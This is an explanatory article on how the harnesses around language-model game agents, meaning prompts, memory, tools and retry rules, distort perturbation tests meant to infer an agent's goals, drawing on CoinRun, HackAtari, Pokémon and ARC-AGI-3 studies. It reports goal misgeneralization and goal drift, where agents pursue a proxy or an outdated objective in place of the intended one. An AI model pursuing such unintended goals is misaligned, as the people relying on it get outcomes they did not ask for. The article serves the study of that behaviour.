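# How Agent Harnesses and Prompts Affect Perturbation Tests of Goals in Language-Model Game Agents

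## What perturbation tests and agent harnesses are

A language-model game agent is a large language model, such as Claude or Gemini, that plays a game through surrounding software. The software shows the model the state of the game, keeps a history for it, runs its tools and turns its replies into moves. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is everything around the model that lets it act. A model and its harness together make up a system. The harness can determine whether the model plays well at all. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made no progress in a variant of a game called TR87 when it had only a short generic prompt and no tools. The same model played the game very well in a harness named Duke. The paper labels the first condition "no harness", though a prompt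 and a loop that carries replies forward already make a small one.

This is a problem for goal attribution, which means inferring from an agent's behaviour what outcome it is pursuing. A perturbation test is one way to make that inference. The experimenter changes one feature of a game, such as an object's location or an enemy's habits, and watches what the agent does next. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers would train an agent, change one feature and see whether the agent still pursued whatever had earned the reward.

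### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how trained agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

In such levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just heads right earn the same reward, so we can't distinguish them by their training scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, against the right-hand wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on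 to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so a count of coins means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared their trained agent with a player that picks at random among rightward moves. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, the random player in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small gap may just reflect a better record of avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their paper promotes a proprietary method from the lead author's company, but the failure they replicated does not depend on it.)

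An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to move right, or it might be trying to reach the wall where the coin had always been. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it, which favours "move right". But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. So even for one fairly small trained agent, different measurements favoured different goals.

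More varied training mostly fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The reward had been correct from the start, but in the usual levels a simpler goal earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization and argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach very bad states.

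### HackAtari

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of test to many more games. They had no access to the Atari games' source code, so they altered the games by overwriting the emulated console's memory during play. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games.

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. In the "Lazy Enemy" variation, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball. Agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent (random play scored −20.1). Agents trained on the variation reached 18.1, so the variation can be learned. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agents trained on ordinary Pong had relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

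Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, concentrated on variations that make a game easier for people, because anyone might score lower on a harder game. They tested several standard algorithms on 17 games and about thirty variations, and every algorithm lost performance overall. To check that the variations were easier, they had roughly 130 people play online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that played from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, although its average on the full set of variations stayed above the human reference score.

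Blüml and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions in training by relying on cues that happened to accompany reward. It is less clear whether a shortcut amounts to a different goal. The CoinRun agent competently brought about another outcome, but the Pong agent mostly lost, and it could equally be described as trying to return the ball but looking for it in the wrong place.

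The Kangaroo result is even harder to interpret. The player climbs to rescue a young kangaroo and can earn points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys and falling coconuts, the trained agents' average score fell from 1,838 to 0, while the human average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents put fighting ahead of rescue. But in the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, agents trained on the version without monkeys also scored 0, so an inability to find the way up would also explain the result.

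All these comparisons concern the perturbation drop, which is the score on the original game minus the score on the perturbed one. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the variations share no common scale of difficulty.

### From a thin interface to a harness

Neither line of work covered the software between game and agent in much detail, and there was little reason to. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks that mapped pixels to game actions. The first HackAtari agents received a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. In the 2025 study, each chosen action lasted four frames, with a 25% chance that the emulator repeated the previous action instead. The wrapper was thin, it stayed the same when the game changed, and the network had trained inside it from the beginning. The agents had no prompt, so researchers did not have to ask whether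 a different one would have prevented a failure.

The interface mattered a little even then. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received a list of the objects on the screen and their properties instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, though most changes to the gameplay still did. However, the agents had been trained on that input, so changing the interface meant training a new policy.

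With a language model the order is reversed, because the model is already trained when someone writes the program that connects it to Pokémon or a grid puzzle. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a harness as a symbolic program that orchestrates calls to the model and handles perception, memory, tool use, recovery and the allocation of computation. Anthropic states on its engineering pages that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. For games, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of attributing performance to the model or the harness. It compares systems by state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it falls outside the harness as defined here.

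A single turn of play shows where each component comes in. Designs differ in detail and sometimes in order, but most follow roughly this course:

1. The harness renders the observation. This is the observation format. In Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, a Pokémon agent gets a screenshot plus a map of the visible tiles in text characters. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of video games, can replace the picture with a table of entries such as "Box at (2,3)", read straight from the game's internal state.

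2. It assembles the prompt. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and never mentions what winning consists of. The harness for Gemini Plays Pokémon, which the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, names the game, tells the model that its goal is to beat it and adds some general tips.

3. It inserts memory, which means choosing what the model still gets to see of earlier turns. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, describes two official configurations for ARC-AGI-3. One keeps the observations and the model's visible replies and deletes the oldest turns when space runs out (rolling truncation). Its prompt also invites the model to repeat in each reply anything worth carrying forward. The other replaces old turns with a summary (compaction) and sends back the model's private reasoning from earlier turns (retained reasoning).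 Gemini Plays Pokémon summarises its history every 100 turns, according to the description in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), and it also stores every explored tile on a map with a count of visits.

4. The controller calls the model. The controller is the code that decides when the model runs, resumes, resets or stops. One turn can involve several calls, because many harnesses have sub-agents, further model calls with specialised prompts. The boulder-puzzle solver in Gemini Plays Pokémon is Gemini again, under different instructions.

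5. The harness runs any tools that the model has requested. The PokéAgent baseline, for example, offers a search algorithm that finds a path across the map. With such a tool the model has only to name a destination, and ordinary code does the navigating.

6. It parses the action, that is, it extracts a legal move from the reply. In ARC-AGI-3 the last action in the reply is the one that counts.

7. It retries or stops. If the reply contains no legal move, the retry logic can ask again, substitute a move or end the game. The controller also enforces limits. The official ARC-AGI-3 evaluation cuts an agent off once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level.

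*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) groups most of these steps into memory, reasoning and a perception–action interface. These categories help with reading the literature, but the seven-step list is more useful for a perturbation test because an experimenter can change any one step without changing the model's weights.

Some harnesses, unlike Atari wrappers, also alter themselves. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues start with little more than a screen, a text map and buttons. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model reads the recent play and rewrites the prompt, sub-agents, stored routines and memory. By the middle of a game, the agent may be following instructions that no experimenter wrote.

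### A missing ability or a different goal

An agent may stop reaching the reward after a perturbation for two broad reasons. One is a capability failure, in which the agent cannot perceive, remember or do what the task requires. The other is that it has kept its skills but may be using them to reach something else. Langosco and colleagues show both in their conference slides, using CoinRun. Changing the contrast of the images corrupts what the agent sees, and its capabilities fail. If the coin is moved instead, the agent still runs and jumps competently, but towards the wrong place.

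They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Take an observed path through the game, τ. One hypothesis is that a goal-directed agent produced it, and the probability of the path on that hypothesis is an average over possible reward functions R, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

The rival hypothesis is a "device", a policy with no goal, and its probability is the same kind of average over policies. Langosco and colleagues call a case goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and the agent hypothesis makes the observed paths more probable on average than the device hypothesis does. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by giving each reward function R a weight proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

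Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. The ​calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.0674 for a path from a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, and it needs a sensible prior over goals, which is hard to obtain. They add that systems of several agents do not fit the scheme naturally. That limitation matters more for a harness with many sub-agents than it did for one network playing from pixels.

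In a language-model agent, each of the seven steps can cause a capability failure without any change of goal. The observation may omit the object that moved, truncation may delete the turn in which the agent learned a rule, or the parser may discard a good move. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra played *ARC-AGI-3*'s TR87 in a harness that let it revise only its own notes. It kept trying wheel positions on the second level and never solved it. Someone who saw only the list of moves might have guessed that its goal was to turn the wheels. In fact, the model was misreading the screen, which revising its notes could not correct. Once the harness also let it write tools for reading the pixels, it cleared that level and finished the game.

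## How a harness can change the outcome of a perturbation test

Changing the harness can turn a failure into a win on an unaltered game, as it did in TR87. A perturbation test also measures how far the score falls when the game changes, and the harness can affect that too.

Let S(M, H, E) be the average score of model M in harness H on environment E, which is either the original game or the perturbed one. The perturbation drop is then

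D(M, H) = S(M, H, original) − S(M, H, perturbed)

Suppose an experimenter wants to know which of two models, A and B, relies more on a coin's usual position. The obvious test puts both models in the same harness H and compares D(A, H) with D(B, H). Using one harness does remove some of its influence. If H adds ten points to every score, the ten points cancel in each drop. If H makes the perturbation ten points less damaging for every model, both drops shrink and the gap between them stays the same. But if H protects A from the perturbation more than it protects B, the difference doesn't cancel. For two harnesses, H1 and H2, the amount left over is the interaction:

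I = [D(A, H1) − D(B, H1)] − [D(A, H2) − D(B, H2)]

If I is zero, the gap between the models is the same in both harnesses, so either harness can be used to measure it. Anyone who tests only in H1 and then makes a general claim about the models assumes that I would be zero for any other reasonable harness.

In the following invented example, the perturbation blocks the usual corridor to an exit. One of the two harnesses has a map tool that finds routes.

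| Model and harness | Original | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no map tool | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| B, no map tool | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| A, map tool | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| B, map tool | 92 | 77 | 15 |

Without the tool, A looks like a model that memorised a route, and B looks like one that is trying to reach the exit. With the tool, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. The interaction is (50 − 10) − (5 − 15) = 50 points, although neither model's weights changed. A may just be bad at planning detours and quick to call a tool, in which case its drops are weak evidence about its goal. Studying A alone would be even less informative, because A's drop would change even if the tool protected all models equally.

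Much of the evidence on whether I is likely to be zero in practice concerns a simpler interaction, between model and harness on unperturbed tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 configurations and concludes that the value of a harness depends on both the model and the task. For instance, a model that makes many errors gains from a harness that catches them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, and its estimates range from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another.

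Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a harness with worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from one task to three. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on banking cases. The choice of harness clearly mattered for two models and made no detectable difference to another, but the formal test for an interaction between model and harness was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that a model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and that each harness tended to produce the same kinds of failure whichever model it ran.

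This simpler kind of interaction can also cancel out. If a harness raises A's score by 20 points more than B's on both versions of a game, the gap between their drops stays the same, and so does the conclusion. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures something closer to the drop itself, though not in games. It compares two harnesses while injecting faults into tasks such as scheduling and travel. Reliability fell by 7.5% in ReAct, where the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10.0% in Reflexion, where it also reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.13 in a simple two-proportion test).

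So an experimenter can't assume that I is zero or that it is large. A harness could alter the drop through different mechanisms, which lead to different mistakes about goals.

### The harness adapts for the model

If an experimenter blocks a corridor and the harness has a pathfinder, the model can keep naming the same destination while the pathfinder computes another route, so the score hardly falls. An observer may then wrongly credit the model with having a goal, or at least with pursuing it robustly around obstacles, when the model never had to deal with the obstacle.

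The effect of a pathfinding tool on the test depends on what the experimenter moved. If the destination has moved, a tool that accepts only coordinates improves the test. The model still has to pick the new coordinates, so its choice is good evidence about its goal, and poor navigation can no longer hide that choice. A tool that accepts "nearest exit" also finds the destination, so the model's request reveals much less about its goal.

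Tools can take over much of the play. In one puzzle in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, an agent needed 133 actions to clear a level by hand but only 20 with a purpose-built solver. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote planning tools partway through and relied on them to get past moving objects and through a maze hidden in fog.

The component that adapts may not have the goal. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a navigation tool that hands control to a separate model to explore the area. That model is instructed to talk to characters and leave maps, but it isn't told the goal. If it found a relocated exit by chance, the system would appear to have adapted well in the log, and an observer might credit the main model with a search it had only delegated.

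An agent may also fail to use a tool that its harness provides. The pathfinder in Gemini Plays Pokémon is another sub-agent, and according to the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the main model can either call it or plot a path by hand. PC Gamer quotes Google's observation that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes forgot the pathfinder for stretches of play when its party was low on health. A perturbation that strengthens the enemies could therefore impair navigation too. The agent would stop reaching its destination, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had stopped trying to get there.

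In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that chose every move in 16 one-player text games without calling a model during play. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. A perturbation test on such a player would test the program, and would provide evidence about the model only as the program's author.

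### The harness blocks adaptation

A harness can also stop a model from responding to a change that the model could otherwise handle. Under rolling truncation, an agent may discover that a door now kills it, lose that turn from its history and walk through the door again. An observer could mistake this for indifference to dying. With stored memory, an agent may instead keep acting on a fact that the perturbation has made false.

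Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured what false entries can do. They used FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal square and dies if it steps on a hole. The agent had a memory with one entry for each of the 64 squares, recording whether the square was safe. Sun and Zhang then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares, always leaving a route to the goal. They showed the agent the whole of the new grid as text. With clustered changes, which made about 14% of the entries false, these were the death rates over 250 runs per condition:

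| Model | No memory | Old memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% |

The same memory added 46 points to GPT-4o's death rate and 4 to Qwen's. With the old memory, GPT-4o's fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps and its successful runs 14.5, which is consistent with the agent walking straight along a path that used to be safe. Sun and Zhang did not report a baseline on unchanged grids, so these results can't show how much performance dropped when the grids changed. Still, accurate notes could hardly have raised GPT-4o's death rate this much.

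This can lead an experimenter to deny a goal that the agent has. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's moves might doubt that it was trying to reach the goal square. If the experimenter had also moved the goal, an agent with an old map might have gone to the goal's former location. That would resemble the CoinRun agents running past the coin, but the reason would be different. When Sun and Zhang had the model check its memory against the grid in batches and remove entries that looked false, GPT-4o's death rate fell to 31.6%. Some runs still ended on a changed square after the check had removed the false entry, so old memory was not the only problem.

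This difficulty also arises outside maps. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a later observation implicitly invalidates an earlier memory, and found that the models often accepted the outdated assumption. The developer's notes in *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* describe a tool that let the model attach permanent labels to map coordinates. The labels fixed a capability failure by keeping the model from forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, but if an experimenter moved a labelled door, its label would still give the old location.

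Lou and colleagues also had Gemini write code that rejects illegal moves before they reach the game. Code written for the original rules might block a move that the perturbation had just made legal, even if the model kept proposing it.

A model can have a wrong map even when the harness didn't cause the error. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B fully visible grids, partly to keep memory out of the experiment. They used small classifiers to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. These moves are weak evidence that the agent lacked the goal, because it may have been heading for the goal on a mistaken map. An experimenter can read a harness's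 memory directly, but has to train a classifier to recover the model's internal map, and the reconstruction is only approximate.

### The harness supplies the goal

An agent may keep to its goal after a perturbation because the harness keeps repeating that goal. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two harnesses for Craftax, a survival game with several floors. The basic harness gives the model the task, the core rules and the conversation so far. The other, Guided Memory, adds a longer game guide, advice for the current floor and a scratchpad for strategy, plans and lessons. The model updates the scratchpad every five steps and after events such as earning a reward. If an experimenter changed the game halfway through, an agent in Guided Memory could look up its aims in the added text, while one in the basic harness would have to recover them from the conversation. An observer could then attribute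 the Guided Memory agent's steadier behaviour to a stable goal in the model, when it was partly due to the added text.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents under pressure to abandon an assigned goal drifted from it significantly less when the system prompt included the short reminder "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits." An agent that drifts without the reminder may still be able to pursue the goal. For this reason, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure goal-directedness relative to what a model's capabilities would allow.

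The harness can also leave evidence of the old goal in the model's context after the experimenter changes the goal. In one experiment from *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a model spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit. The experimenters then edited the system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions, and ran 10 more steps without clearing the earlier messages. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The paper does not determine whether they missed the edit or chose to follow the earlier context.

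In a game, an agent might still head for the east door after the objective has moved to the west door. It may be following its own old messages or a plan in its scratchpad, and it might go west if its history were cleared. If so, an observer who concluded that training had given the model a fixed preference for the east door would be mistaken, and would have missed that the model had the new goal.

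### The harness forgives errors or ends the run

Many failures in games have more to do with illegal or badly formatted moves than with poor strategy. Lou and colleagues cite a Kaggle chess competition in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1% of mistakes were actions that the harness could not parse, and 37.9% were illegal moves. *ChessArena* (2025) found that illegal moves became significantly more common when the harness did not list the legal ones. The harness's retry logic determines whether such a mistake leads to an extra model call or a lost game.

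To see how much this can matter, suppose that a game lasts 50 moves and that each try produces a legal move with probability p. The harness allows k tries for each move and ends the run if all of them fail. If the tries are independent, the probability of completing the game is

[1 − (1 − p)^k]^50

Suppose a perturbation, such as an unfamiliar board notation, cuts p from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the agent's goal.

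| Tries per move | Original | Perturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | about 0% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 88.2% | 13.0% | 75.2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 66.9% | 32.5 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 92.3% | 7.7 |

The perturbation has exactly the same effect on the model in every row, but the size of the drop depends on how many tries the harness allows. With one try, the agent hardly ever finishes the original game, so there is little room for a drop. With three, the drop is visible. With four, it shrinks back to 7.7 points because the agent nearly always finishes both versions.

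The rows could be misread in different ways. With one try, the agent fails in both versions, so someone might conclude that it isn't trying to finish at all. With two or three tries, the large drop might suggest that the agent had been pursuing some feature of the original game, when it was only making more illegal moves. With four, the high scores might suggest that the agent has a goal that survives the change, though the calculation doesn't show which goal it has. A harness that substitutes its own move after a failure creates another problem, because the record then includes moves that the model never chose.

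In practice, a model's successive tries at a move are not independent. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, studied eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On average, adding an illegal move and its error message to the history made the model more likely to play that move again. The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and one showed the reverse. For moves the model had already been likely to play, the record instead made a repeat less likely, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, still repeated 38% of them.

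Gumaan found that telling the model not to repeat the move had no effect, and that a clean retry, which leaves the failed attempt out of the history, led to the most repetition. The clean-retry result makes sense under greedy decoding, where the same prompt gives the same answer. If a model repeats every failed move, three tries are no better than one, and completion of the original game falls from 99.4% back to 7.7%. Much larger models may behave differently.

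In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), twelve frontier models had to win Chinese-chess endgames against an engine. A stopping rule ended the trial after more than three illegal moves in a row. When the harness refreshed the board after each move and offered tools for inspecting and simulating positions, 2.7% of trials ended on an invalid or missing action. Without these aids, 27.6% did, and the average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

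The two conditions also had different prompts, so the missing board might not fully explain the lower win rates. Chai and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and removed the refreshes and the tools, testing the two strongest models on positions they had solved before. GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of trials with the aids and 38.1% without them, compared with 9.5% in the original restricted condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 48.3%, 41.7% and 20.0% respectively. Much of the fall seems to have come from the prompt and the feedback. An observer who treated the original condition as a simple test of memory would have misread the capability failure, even before considering the models' goals.

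### The harness moves scores to a floor or a ceiling

Any part of a harness that raises or lowers scores can also limit how far they can drop. A model that scores 4% on the original game can't lose more than 4 percentage points. In the Chinese-chess study, nine of the twelve models won at most 0.8% of trials in the restricted condition. Chai and colleagues had already used only fairly short endgames, because nearly every model would have scored zero on longer ones.

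Even with an elaborate harness, an agent can score at the floor, where a perturbation cannot lower its score any further. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an agent with three levels of control, dedicated memory and plans that it revised by reflecting on its play. They tested it on two fan-made Pokémon games that models know little about, and it did not reach the first major milestone, obtaining a Pokémon, in either game. If an experimenter moved a later town or changed a later battle, the agent's milestone score would be zero before and after. An experimenter might then conclude that the agent had a robust goal by looking only at the drop of zero, or that it had no goal by looking only at the perturbed score.

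When scores are near the maximum, the usual mistake is to overestimate robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested how well agents recover from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses. Most models' scores for robustness to these faults clustered near the maximum of 1.0 on one benchmark and stayed high on another, while sensitivity to reworded instructions varied much more. The paper acknowledges that its perturbations cover only a limited part of what agents meet in deployment, so the high scores may partly reflect mild tests. In a game, a harness that brings every model's score close to 100% could hide a dependence on the feature the experimenter changed.

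Rescaling can help when scores are near 0% or 100%. On the log-odds scale, which replaces a success rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)), a fall from 99% to 95% is about ten times as large as a fall from 52% to 48%. If the scores in the map-tool example are success rates, the reversal remains on this scale, so the ceiling alone did not produce it. Without the tool, A drops by 2.60 and B by 0.54. With the tool, A drops by 0.75 and B by 1.23. But the log-odds of exactly 0% or 100% are infinite, and a score of zero doesn't show whether an agent nearly succeeded or never came close.

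## The same model in different complete harnesses: Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

Much of the evidence about harnesses in games comes from running the same model in different complete harnesses. These comparisons measure how much a harness changes a model's score on an unaltered game, so they can't measure a perturbation drop. Many of the examples come from Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3. Language models have seen a lot of text about Pokémon, including what the player has to do next, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 they have to infer the rules and goals of unfamiliar games.

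### The public Pokémon runs

In 2025, developers began streaming language models' attempts to finish Pokémon games, and each stream had its own harness. In *The PokéAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues set out what the best-known ones supplied in mid-2025 (the developers have since changed them):

| Stream | What the model saw | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, state of its team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
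| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, state of its team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a minimap built by the model | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, positions of objects, properties of tiles | Pathfinding sub-agent, code execution, tools written by the model | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |

The additions to the screenshot mattered because the models of the time could barely make out the screen. The developer's *Research Notes* on running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 describe an overlay that coloured impassable tiles red and passable ones cyan. Without it, the models spent a lot of time trying to walk through walls. They would also invent a location and act on it unless a line of text named the current town.

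Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and Claude took 35,000 actions to get through a small section of its game. Karten and colleagues argue that these headline results can't be compared. The projects don't share a definition of a step, an action or a turn. With a pathfinder, one decision may cover a walk across the screen that would otherwise take a dozen button presses. Hours aren't comparable either, because all three streams froze the game while the model was thinking, so the total depended on how fast the model ran as well as how well it played.

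Gemini's completion time also varied between runs of the same model. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the first completion took 813 hours, while the independent developer, Joel Zhang, was still changing the harness. The 406 hours come from a later run with the finished harness. The finished harness may explain much of the difference, but there was only one run of each kind, so some of it could be luck. A perturbation during the first run would have been impossible to interpret, because Zhang was changing the harness in response to the agent's failures.

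*Research Notes* tried to avoid this problem by giving three models nearly the same harness. Some differences were necessary because identical messages would have handicapped at least one model. Claude received the description of the game state as about seven separate pieces of text in a tool result. Gemini needed the description as one long string before the screenshot, or it did not consistently take in the image. o3 often overlooked information in tool results, so the harness's developer moved it to a follow-up message. In this near-common harness, the developer wasn't convinced that Gemini 2.5 Pro was meaningfully better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Gemini had got further on its own stream.

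### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues set a common task of playing Pokémon Emerald from the beginning until defeating the first gym leader. They divided the route into 15 milestones. The game runs in real time, so it continues while the agent reasons. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

Their five dimensions for comparing systems are state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. Feedback covers how the agent finds out whether its actions worked, including whether a second model call reviews its play. None of the streamed systems used fine-tuning.

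Without a harness, frontier models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops. Karten and colleagues ran five frontier models in their own harness, which provides pathfinding, game knowledge, compaction and sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes.

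The comparison with coding agents is more informative than the one with bare models. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses that AI companies built for programming. In the challenge, they received the same information that the PokéAgent harness supplied (a screenshot, a map and the contents of the player's team and bag) and had tools for pressing buttons and finding paths. Yet they lost coherence over the thousands of decisions that the route requires, even with models that succeeded in the PokéAgent harness. They often misjudged how far they had got in the game.

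Both kinds of harness provided aids for vision and navigation, so these probably can't explain much of that gap. Karten and colleagues attribute it to long-term memory and to detailed plans that the agent keeps revising. That is plausible, but their harness was also designed for this game and had a critic, more tools and several sub-agents. In a perturbation test, an agent that wrongly treats a parcel as undelivered might keep returning to the same building and seem to prefer that building to the new objective.

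A harness doesn't have to start with all of these components. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues, reports that on Pokémon Red and Emerald, a self-revising harness needed substantially fewer button presses than a minimal one and closed most of the gap to a version engineered by experts.

### Vision-only runs of Pokémon FireRed

Models released in 2026 seem to need much less help. Anthropic states on its launch page for Claude Fable 5 that the model beat Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". It adds that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools in their harnesses. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a visual overlay in the 2025 stream. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)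 makes a similar claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, crediting the GPT Plays Pokémon stream.

Neither completion is well documented. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a time-lapse video, but no code, step count or number of attempts. The post describes a single run of Fable 5 in an independently built harness of about 800 lines, on a Chinese fan translation of the game. The model won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run ended at its limit of 2,000 turns. This supports the claim that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, but doesn't confirm that it can finish the game that way.

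"Vision-only" describes how the model sees the game, but the model still runs in a harness. In the replication, Fable 5 received its own notes with every screenshot, and every 20 turns the harness replaced the history with a summary that the model had written. The prompt was about 350 words long and mostly gave procedural advice. It included an instruction to treat the notes as guesses, which the blogger had added after a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns.

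So these runs don't contradict the finding that bare models make no real progress in Emerald. They suggest that a much thinner harness is enough for newer models, but the comparison is loose because FireRed is a different game and the PokéAgent Challenge ranks agents by elapsed time, which penalises slow reasoning. The FireRed replication also ran in real time, but nothing depended on elapsed time, and Pokémon mostly waits for the player to press a button. Anthropic hasn't said whether its run paused the game.

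The blogger then read the model's reasoning and found that much of it came from memory, although the prompt included an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. Fable 5 predicted that its rival would choose Charmander before he did. It also wrote down where to collect an errand item, and from whom, 141 turns before receiving it. An experimenter who removes every objective from the harness may therefore still leave a full list of objectives in the model's weights.

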